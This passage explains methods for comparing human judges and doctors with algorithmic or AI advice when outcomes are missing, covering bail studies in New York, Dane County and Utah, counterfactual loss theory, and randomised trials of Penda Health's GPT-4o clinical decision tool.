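The simulation requires a stronger assumption than contraction does. To reduce crime without jailing more people, the algorithm must release some defendants whom judges jailed, and their outcomes are missing. The researchers filled in those outcomes using released defendants with the same predicted risk. Suppose the algorithm jails 10 defendants whom judges released, 6 of whom would miss court, and releases 10 whom judges jailed, 1 of whom would miss court according to predictions from their records. The algorithm appears to reduce missed court appearances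 by 5. But if the judges jailed the second group because of warning signs in the courtroom, and 6 of them would actually have missed court, there is no reduction.

In one check on this worry, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the records, and used its predictions to decide whom to jail. Its decisions were better than the judges'. If judges had gained much from impressions that the records omit, removing those impressions should have made the decisions worse. The result suggests that, on average, the impressions added more noise than information, though some judges may still use them well.

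Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the judges' goals could explain their decisions. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violence, or to avoid jailing a larger share of one racial group. But in the simulations every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities, which makes those two goals a weaker explanation. The checks can't cover goals that the data don't measure. For example, a judge who releases a risky defendant because a child at home has no other carer has not made a prediction mistake.

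### Testing judges one at a time

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) notes that comparing an algorithm with all the judges pooled assumes that judges share goals, that those goals do not depend on the kind of defendant, and that all judges have equally good private information. Rambachan instead examines judges individually and asks whether any goals and private information could make a judge's decisions sensible.

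Without further restrictions, the answer is always yes. A judge may care about every characteristic of a defendant, or the detained defendants may have been far more dangerous than anyone can tell from the records. The researcher must therefore specify which characteristics, such as race and age, may affect the judge's goals, and must limit what the detained defendants could have done if released.

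Because the rota gives lenient and stricter judges similar defendants, the lenient judges' records limit how many of the stricter judges' detainees could have been rearrested if released. In the earlier example, the lenient judges' 100 cases include 18 known rearrests and 10 unknown outcomes, so between 18 and 28 of any similar 100 defendants would be rearrested if all were released. Among the stricter judges' 100 defendants, 16 were released and rearrested. Between 2 and 12 of the 20 they detained would therefore have been rearrested, a rate between 10% and 60%. Without the lenient judges' records, the possible range would be 0% to 100%.

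A judge with consistent goals and accurate beliefs releases people below some level of risk and detains people above it. Private information may move an individual across the line, but the average risk of the people released in any group must still be no higher than the line, and the average risk of the people detained in any group no lower. Among defendants alike in the characteristics that affect the judge's goals, this gives a condition that the data can contradict:

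highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper bound on the failure rate in any detained group

Suppose 40% of the high-risk defendants a judge releases miss court, while at most 25% of the low-risk defendants the judge jails would have missed it. The judge has ranked the two groups in the wrong order, and no private information the judge has can justify that ranking.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges in New York with the most cases. Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have produced 134,062 groups with an average of 4.24 cases each, so the test grouped them into ten levels of predicted risk instead. The prediction model was trained on other judges' cases and was only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, it rated the first as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

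| Characteristics that may affect a judge's goals | Judges failing the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The last column adjusts for the fact that some of the 25 judges would fail the test by chance. Rambachan's main finding, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest figure in that column. The other judges may make mistakes too, since the test detects only mistakes that no permitted goals or private information can explain.

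The judges who failed behaved as if the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they were. Their largest errors all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. This suggests letting an algorithm decide only at the extremes of risk. Rambachan evaluated this by scoring decisions on a weighted combination of missed court dates and detentions, assuming the worst case that the bounds allow for unknown outcomes. Replacing these judges' decisions only at the extremes never did worse than leaving them alone, and improved the score by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could reduce the score by up to 25%, depending on how much weight detention received.

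The published version, Rambachan (2024), also concludes that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes is better than the status quo. An algorithm that predicts better than a judge can therefore still do worse if it replaces the judge in every case. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a risk score alone did worse than the judge, although the score was much simpler than the New York algorithm.

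### When judges overrule an algorithm

Many American judges now see a risk score before deciding, so their records show how judges decide with AI support. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what judges add when they depart from the algorithm's recommendation. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, their data came from one American city and began in October 2016.

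Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges used more of the relevant private information and reacted less to highly salient events.

This complicates the imitation test in New York, because private information can be useless on average and still help a few judges decide better. Bad overrides would outnumber good ones if the court allowed them all, but forbidding them all would lose the good ones. Letting only the best judges override might work better than either policy, but a judge can have a good record through luck. The court would need to check its choice of judges on cases it had not used to select them.

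Judges can also override a recommendation for reasons other than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. The judges returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. They probably followed more recommendations because a release that ended badly would have hurt them more before an election, rather than because they had become better at predicting behaviour for a few weeks.

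Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a related effect in the other direction. Bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with recommendations reducing the blame judges expect if a released defendant commits a crime, since they can point to the advice. An analyst who treats every decision as a forecast of misconduct will mistake caution about blame for poor prediction.

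### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face a similar problem when they decide whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart. A test can show whether a patient has a blockage, but nobody learns what it would have found in an untested patient. In a 2022 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an algorithm to predict which tests would find a blockage and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices.

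Doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and those patients gained little from the tests. This half of the comparison resembles contraction, because an analyst can start with the patients of doctors who test often and remove the least promising tests, whose results are already recorded.

The other half concerns patients whom the algorithm rated as high risk but doctors did not test. These patients have no test results, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to them afterwards. Many later had serious heart problems or died. Later illness is useful evidence because it can be observed even without a test, whereas a jailed defendant cannot miss court. But it does not show that a test would have helped. The doctor may have known that a patient was too frail for surgery, and such a patient is likely to do badly with or without a test.

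To address this, the researchers used differences between hospital shifts. Some teams test more than others, and patients do not choose their team. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing had better outcomes, but more testing made little difference to patients overall. A hospital that looked only at the average could have concluded that it should test less, even though its high-risk patients needed more tests.

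A team that tests more may also be better at other parts of its work, such as spotting a deteriorating patient or starting drugs promptly. The estimated benefit of testing would then include benefits that came from the rest of the care. The benefit is concentrated among high-risk patients, which is somewhat reassuring, but careful teams might also help those patients most.

### Unequal caseloads and unequal skill

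Bail studies have a similar weakness if lenient and strict judges see different defendants. In the contraction example, there were 12 rearrests under the algorithm and 16 under the stricter judges. If the stricter judges' defendants were a third more likely to be rearrested, perhaps because those judges sat on Saturday nights, that could explain the whole difference.

Rambachan therefore compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year, and checked whether lenient and strict judges had defendants with similar recorded characteristics. These characteristics were similar in every group except young Black defendants. That exception matters because, when the test allowed race and age to affect judges' goals, 75% of the judges who failed it made their largest error on Black defendants. A second analysis, which did not depend on the rota, assumed that detained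 defendants would miss court at no more than a chosen multiple of the rate for released defendants. Its findings were similar.

"Release" must also mean the same thing for every judge. In New York, judges can release a defendant without conditions, set bail or refuse it, and researchers usually reduce these choices to release or detention. Someone who has paid bail can lose that money by missing court. If strict judges release mainly people who have paid bail and lenient judges release people without conditions, the lenient judges' records will overstate how often the strict judges' defendants would miss court.

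Differences in skill are a separate problem for contraction, because the algorithm's result includes the lenient judges' first 10 detentions. Suppose 9 of those 10 people would have been rearrested, which makes 27 potential rearrests among the 100 defendants. If less skilled judges had made the first 10 detentions and caught only 5, there would have been 22 rearrests among the 90 people released. The algorithm's further detentions would prevent 6 of these, leaving 16, the same as the stricter judges. Its apparent advantage would therefore have come from the lenient judges' skill. Rambachan's bounds avoid this problem, because the range of 18 to 28 rearrests holds whatever the lenient judges' skill, provided that the caseloads are alike.

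### Cases on which every expert agrees

Even a large group of judges may include nobody lenient enough to release certain defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common, because experts often agree when they share the same knowledge. If every judge detains people accused of a particular kind of violence, assigning cases to different judges will not show what those people would have done if released. The overlap condition therefore fails in the cases where an AI recommendation that differed from the judges' decisions would be most controversial.

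The paper proposes adding such cases to the training data with the label that the experts' shared decision implies. For example, a defendant whom every judge would detain is labelled as someone who would have offended. This can teach an algorithm what experts already know, but it replaces the missing outcome with their opinion. If the experts share a mistake, an algorithm that correctly disagrees with them will be scored as wrong. When nobody knows whether the agreement reflects expertise, the paper suggests using the added labels instead to examine how far a model departs from the consensus.

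### When arrests stand in for crimes

All these comparisons use an outcome that a court or hospital records. Rearrest depends on what defendants do and on where police look. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods offend, but police catch 60% of offenders in one and 30% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 12% and 6%. An algorithm trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier and detain them first. For every 100 people it detains there instead of in the second, contraction will count 6 fewer rearrests, although the number of crimes is the same.

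Better data will not necessarily correct this. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues, contrary to a common view, that adding information to a risk score can make it worse. When arrest stands in for crime, including a defendant's address may improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime. Testing the algorithm on more arrest records would favour the version that includes the address. Missed court dates depend less on differences in policing, but a defendant may miss one because they fled or because their bus was late.

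Policies with the same detention rate can be compared without deciding how many rearrests justify jailing one more person. But they may jail different people, and a court may reject a more accurate policy because its errors fall mainly on one group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* provides a method for examining this trade-off between accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing. It measures accuracy separately for two groups and measures fairness by how differently the policy treats them, such as in their release rates.

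An algorithm is a defensible compromise if no alternative could improve one of these measures without worsening another. The method then checks whether the existing algorithm meets this standard under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it doesn't, the method constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The October 2026 draft proves these results mathematically, and applications to real data are still in preparation.

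## Randomising who sees the advice

The studies of bail records in New York depend on the court having assigned similar cases to both lenient and strict judges. Researchers can create their own comparison by randomising whether a judge sees the AI's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues built their framework on this design. The judge still makes every decision, so researchers can run the trial even where the law requires a human to decide.

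Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in which the judge either releases a defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay, or demands cash bail. They assess both decisions by a single potential outcome, whether the defendant would reoffend (be arrested for a new crime) if released. An error is either a harmful release, where the defendant then reoffends, or needless cash bail, where the defendant would not have reoffended if released. The court sees every harmful release, but it can't tell which bail orders were needless.

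### Why the change in errors can be known

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it, and chance determines which cases go in which group.

| | Released, reoffended | Released, did not reoffend | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 180 | 570 | 250 |
| With advice | 170 | 590 | 240 |

With advice, harmful releases fall from 180 to 170, or by 1 percentage point. To compare needless bail, let N be the number of people in each group who would not reoffend if released. Because the groups were assigned at random, N is the same in both, apart from chance differences. The judge released 570 of these people without advice and 590 with it, leaving N − 570 and N − 590 with needless bail. N is unknown, but the difference is 20 people whatever its value. Needless bail therefore falls by 2 percentage points, and total errors fall by 3.

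The exact error rates are unknown. N is at least 590, because that many people in the second group were released and did not reoffend, and at most 820, because 180 people in the first group did reoffend. The judge therefore made between 200 and 430 errors without advice and between 170 and 400 with it. These ranges overlap almost entirely, but for any given N the judge made 30 fewer errors with advice.

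The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If a harmful release costs 1 and a needless bail order costs c, the change in cost from showing the advice is:

(change in harmful releases) − c × (change in releases without reoffending)

The PNAS article has the wrong sign in one step of the derivation, but its final theorem is correct. In the example the change is −10 − 20c, so the advice helps however bad a needless bail order is. If the advice had instead made the judge stricter, with 170 harmful releases and 550 successful ones, the change would be −10 + 20c. The advice would then help only if a needless bail order were less than half as bad as a harmful release.

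Chance is a bigger problem here than the missing outcomes. With 1,000 cases per group, the 3-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 6.7 points, so it could easily be luck. Distinguishing a fall of this size from no change would take about 5,000 cases per group.

As in the studies that rely on a rota, analysts do not need to know why the judge chose bail. But the advice must affect defendants only through the judge's decision, and showing it in one case must not change the decision in another.

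### What the trial reveals about the AI alone

No defendant in such a trial has a case that the AI decides by itself. But the software can produce a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw one. Suppose the 1,000 cases without advice divide as follows:

| | AI recommends release | AI recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 540 | 210 (60 reoffended, 150 did not) |
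| Judge orders cash bail | 80 (outcome if released unknown) | 170 |

Cases where the judge and the AI agree do not affect the difference between their error counts, because both are right or both are wrong. In the 210 cases where only the AI wanted bail, it would have prevented 60 harmful releases but added 150 needless bail orders, making 90 more errors than the judge. In the 80 cases where only the judge wanted bail, the AI is wrong about everyone who would have reoffended and the judge is wrong about the rest, so the AI could make anywhere from 80 fewer errors to 80 more. Overall, the AI alone makes between 10 and 170 more errors than the judge alone, which raises the error rate by 1 to 17 percentage points.

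The group with advice can narrow this range. Suppose the judge, after seeing the advice, released 560 of the 620 people whom the AI would release, and 445 of them did not reoffend. Without advice, the judge released 540 such people, and 420 did not reoffend. Since the groups are alike, at least 445 of the 620 people in the group without advice would not have reoffended if all had been released. Only 420 of them were among the 540 the judge released, so at least 25 were among the 80 whom the judge gave bail. At most 55 of those 80 would therefore have reoffended, which narrows the AI's excess to between 1 and 12 points.

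Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the narrowest possible bounds, for cases with the same recorded characteristics, have this width:

(1 + c) × (share the AI would release − R − S)

R is the share of all cases in which the AI recommended release, the judge released the defendant, and the defendant reoffended. S is the same except that the defendant did not reoffend. For each, the analyst uses the figure from the group where it is larger. In the example, with c = 1, the width is 2 × (62% − 12% − 44.5%), or 11 points.

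The width of the bounds depends on how often the judge orders bail when the AI recommends release. Disagreements in which the judge releases the defendant don't widen the bounds, because release reveals the outcome. This makes a harsh AI easier to evaluate than a lenient one. If an AI would release many people for whom judges order bail, the bounds may be too wide to show whether it is better.

The result also depends on c, which is how bad a needless bail order is relative to a harmful release. In the example, the judge alone is certain to do better if c is above 0.86, and the AI alone is certain to do better only if c is below 0.04. Between those values, the data do not determine which is better.

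### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring system that uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and criminal record. It scores the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then turns the two scores and the flag into a recommendation for release or cash bail.

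In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the score if the number was even. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not manipulate which cases got a score.

The PNAS analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases in the trial.

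| | Both release | Only the score recommends bail | Only the judge orders bail | Both bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score (943) | 510 | 195 | 89 | 149 |
| Judge with the score (948) | 543 | 162 | 70 | 173 |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge released 705 people in each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. They call their estimates relatively precise, but they could have missed a small effect. Imai and colleagues report a slightly earlier version of the data, in which 211 of the people released without the score reoffended and 494 did not. With the score, 202 reoffended and 503 did not. Applying the formula to these counts, with equal costs and no statistical adjustment, gives a fall in errors of 1.7 points, plus or minus about 7.3, so the score could have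 reduced or increased errors by several points.

Following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. In the cases the judge decided without seeing the score, it recommended cash bail in 36%, while the judge ordered it in 25%. Suppose that 70% of the 195 people for whom only the score recommended bail did not reoffend, which is the rate among everyone released. The judge would then have avoided about 137 needless bail orders. Even if all 89 of the judge's bail orders that the score did not recommend were needless, following the score would still have produced 48 more.

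The score and the judge generally did not differ significantly on harmful releases, so the overall comparison depends on how bad needless bail is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge alone preferable when a needless bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the score alone was not preferable at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

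This is weaker than the paper's general conclusion that the score is less accurate than the judge. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the interim data on new crimes do not settle whether the score or the judge makes fewer errors. The evidence against the score was stronger for missed court dates and violent crimes, where Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint that it made significantly more errors overall.

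They also asked when a judge should see the score and when a judge should follow it. For the second question they chose a cautious rule, under which the judge defers only if doing so would reduce errors even in the worst case within the bounds. The answer to both questions was only when the defendant had fairly high scores for missing court and new crime, and a flag for violence. The estimated gains were small. Showing the score only in those cases would reduce errors by about 1 point, and following it only in those cases would reduce them by at least 0.4 points.

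They tested Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have surpassed. It received the same facts as the scoring system and had to choose between release and cash bail. It recommended needless bail substantially more often than the judge imposed it, with no clear difference in harmful releases. This result is little evidence about current models, but researchers could run a newer one on the same cases without a new trial, because the bounds apply to any system that can make a recommendation from the recorded data.

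Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score changed some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants reoffended when the score was available and 27% when it was not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

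These comparisons measure what happened to defendants rather than how many decisions were wrong, so they do not directly update the estimates of needless bail. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

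### Limits of the design and the trial

The trial took place in one county. Ben-Michael and colleagues say a single judge made the decisions, but Griffin and colleagues refer to several court commissioners. A judge elsewhere might use the score better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their figures as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final analysis.

Spillover between cases could also hide an effect. A judge who saw the score in half the cases might learn which facts it emphasises and use them in the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would understate how much the score changed the judge's decisions. The researchers kept only each person's first arrest to make spillover less likely, but this would not stop a judge from applying what they learned from one person's case to another's.

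Defendants were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen a score, but at a Dane County hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, the official called the case close and said he would order release and "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". A defendant who hears this might behave differently afterwards, and the score would then have an effect other than through the decision. Lawyers on both sides could also see the score, according to Griffin and colleagues. If it changed what they argued in court, the trial measured the effect of informing the lawyers as well as the judge.

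A more basic limit is that the framework defines a correct decision by what would happen after release and ignores what would happen after cash bail. Many people given cash bail pay it and go home rather than being detained. Imai and colleagues report that 53 of the 238 people who received cash bail without the score reoffended. If they would also have reoffended after an ordinary release, the framework counts their bail orders as correct even though the orders did not prevent them from reoffending.

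Such cases may be common. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, and suggest this as one reason the score had no effect on outcomes. The other reason they suggest is that the score did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well.

Imai and colleagues tried to distinguish people whom bail would deter from people who would reoffend regardless. To do so, they had to assume no unmeasured confounding, but lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, and the researchers did not have that information. They therefore tested how sensitive their findings were to violations of the assumption.

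### When several potential outcomes matter

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four types according to what they would do after each decision.

| Type | Reoffends if released | Reoffends after cash bail | Bail under the PNAS definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Needless |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Correct |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Needless |

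A court might reasonably want to treat all four types differently. For example, it might consider bail worse for a backlash case, where the bail order causes a crime, than for a safe one. But nobody can observe a defendant's type, because it depends on both potential outcomes.

Koch and Imai's *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) works out which such judgements data can support. A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. An ordinary loss depends on the action taken and its result, while a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the other actions. A companion paper, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), shows that preferences based on such losses are coherent, so someone who holds them will not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

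Coherent preferences can still be impossible to apply. Suppose a hospital wants to follow the principle "first, do no harm" when giving blood thinners. It counts each bad outcome as 1, but as 2 if the drug caused it. Here are two possible populations of 100 patients:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome only under monitoring | 10 | 30 |
| Bad outcome only on the drug | 0 | 20 |
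| Bad outcome either way | 20 | 0 |
| Good outcome either way | 70 | 50 |

In both populations, 30% of patients do badly under monitoring and 20% do badly on the drug. Monitoring everyone has a total loss of 30 in each population. Treating everyone has a loss of 20 in population A, where the drug causes none of the bad outcomes, but 40 in population B, where it causes all of them. The hospital should use the drug in A and avoid it in B, but it could not find out which population it has from a randomised trial of the drug, however large.

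Koch and Imai prove that data can determine the difference in expected loss between any two policies only if the loss is additive. An additive loss has this form:

loss = h(all potential outcomes) + Σ over actions k of w_k(action taken, outcome under k)

Each w term depends on only one potential outcome. The h term may combine them in any way, but it has the same value whatever action the expert takes, so it cancels when we compare policies. The hospital's loss is not additive, because whether the drug caused a bad outcome depends on both potential outcomes together. If the drug could never harm anyone, population B would be impossible and the problem would disappear. Koch and Imai prove a general version of this for yes-or-no outcomes, but it does not apply here because blood thinners do cause harm.

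When there are only two actions, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss. In the bail example, counting needless bail orders requires knowing outcomes that nobody sees. The court can instead add 1 to the loss for each harmful release and subtract c for each successful one, since it sees both outcomes. This changes each group's total loss but not the difference between the two groups.

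With three or more actions, an additive loss can make the ranking of two actions depend on what would have happened under a third, which an ordinary loss cannot do. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain defendants, and detention prevents all crime. A crime adds 10 to the loss, detention adds 4, and detaining someone who would not have reoffended under supervision adds a further regret of 3. In each of two groups of defendants, 60% would reoffend if released, so release has an average loss of 6 in both. Under supervision, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second would not reoffend. Detention therefore has an average loss of 6.4 in the first group and 5.2 in the second, so it is worse than release for the first group but better for the second. An ordinary loss with the same values for everyone would rank release and detention the same way in both groups, because it does not depend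 on what would have happened under supervision.

### The stronger assumptions in Utah

*Triage Score* applies additive losses to a second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, with 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. To evaluate the AI alone, Imai and colleagues must assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding in the judges' decisions. The PNAS framework avoids both assumptions but gives bounds instead of a single estimate. When there are only two actions, comparing judges with and without the score does not require the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

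That assumption is relatively plausible in Utah because judges decided online from written files, without a hearing at which they could see the defendant or listen to a lawyer. The researchers obtained those files, including the police officers' accounts of the arrests, and used Llama 3 to turn the text into numbers for the statistical analysis. If the files contain everything the judges knew about the defendants, the researchers had all the information about them that could have influenced the decisions. But the numbers might still miss a detail in an officer's account that affected a judge's decision. The assumption is much harder to defend where lawyers argue in person, as in Dane County.

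Overlap is also somewhat limited. Without the score, judges released only about 18% of defendants on a promise to return, and in 53% of all cases they ordered cash bail although the score's recommendation was release. The evidence about what happens after release therefore comes from a minority of cases.

The score was more lenient than judges in Utah but harsher than those in Dane County. Showing it to Utah judges raised the release rate to about 24%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how heavily each decision and outcome is penalised. Imai and colleagues fixed the penalty for a crime after release at 1 and varied the penalties for cash bail and for a crime after bail, as well as an extra "regret" penalty for decisions that turned out to be unnecessary. As the penalty for cash bail rose, judges with the score did better than judges without it under a wider range of the other values.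 A small regret penalty also favoured the score, but increasing it further had less effect, because their formula also penalised releasing people whom bail would have deterred.

The weights that the researchers gave to different outcomes also changed the policy they would recommend. Under some sets of weights, the best simple rule they found ordered much less cash bail than the judges did, and under others it ordered more. They chose the weights for illustration, and say that a court using the method would have to set its own.

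## Clinical trials of decision support

Hospitals can test AI advice much as Dane County tested its risk score, by randomly choosing who sees it. Clinical trials usually compare patients' outcomes, so there is no need to define a correct decision, and no outcome is missing from the comparison. But these trials compare experts who have AI advice with experts who don't, so they don't evaluate the AI alone.

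### What a trial of advice measures

Advice can help or harm a patient only by changing what the clinician does. The effect of offering it is therefore:

effect of offering advice = share of patients whose care it changes × average effect of those changes

In the example of the thousand patients, the AI and the expert disagree about 300. Suppose the AI's action would lower the rate of bad outcomes in those cases from 20% to 15%. An expert who always followed the AI would have 15 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. An expert who followed it in 40% of disagreements, without being able to tell which patients would benefit, would have only 6 fewer, and the overall rate would fall from 13% to 12.4%.

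A trial may find no difference because clinicians ignored good advice, or because the effects of good and bad advice cancelled out. Low adherence is not always a fault, since clinicians who can tell good recommendations from bad ones could do better than the AI alone.

Researchers must also decide whom to randomise. If they randomise patients, each clinician works both with the tool and without it, which creates the same risk of spillover, or contamination, as in Dane County. If the control group receives a fifth of the benefit, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth, and the trial needs about 1.6 times as many patients to detect it.

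Randomising clinicians or whole hospitals reduces contamination, but it requires more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. The sample must grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who share a clinician. With 90 patients per clinician, a ρ of only 0.006 gives a design effect of about 1.5, so 9,000 patients provide about as much information as 6,000 patients with independent outcomes.

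### The first Penda study

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the visit, and the clinician must acknowledge it but can then ignore it.

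*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

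The table covers the main study period, which began in March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

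The tool's benefit seems to have depended largely on persuading clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as those who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% afterwards. Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid mistakes before it flagged them, and the share of their visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35%.

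The physicians who rated the records often disagreed about what counted as an error. Pairs of raters scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A bias shared by the raters would be more serious, and relying only on the written record may have caused one. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but did not write it down could be marked as having made an error, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

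When two OpenAI models rated the same kind of records, the measured reductions in treatment errors were larger, at 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest caution because clinicians had been revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria, and another language model was rating those notes. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

The patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients responded. Among patients whose records the physicians had rated, those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest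 that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

Two patients died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The silent version had produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant in the AI group with low oxygen, whose case came in the first month of the study, when clinicians could not reliably see the alerts. The study describes both deaths as potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly, which is a judgement about an outcome that no one could observe.

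### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial funded by the Gates Foundation began at Penda's 16 clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool.

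The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had AI Consult.

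In a review of 2,000 visits, the ratings again favoured AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favours AI Consult, though the difference was not significant because the 95% interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1.

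NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures with the tool, which was not statistically significant. For the same patients, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave raw failure rates that were slightly higher with the tool, at 2.2% against 2.0%.

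An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| High-risk clinic | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

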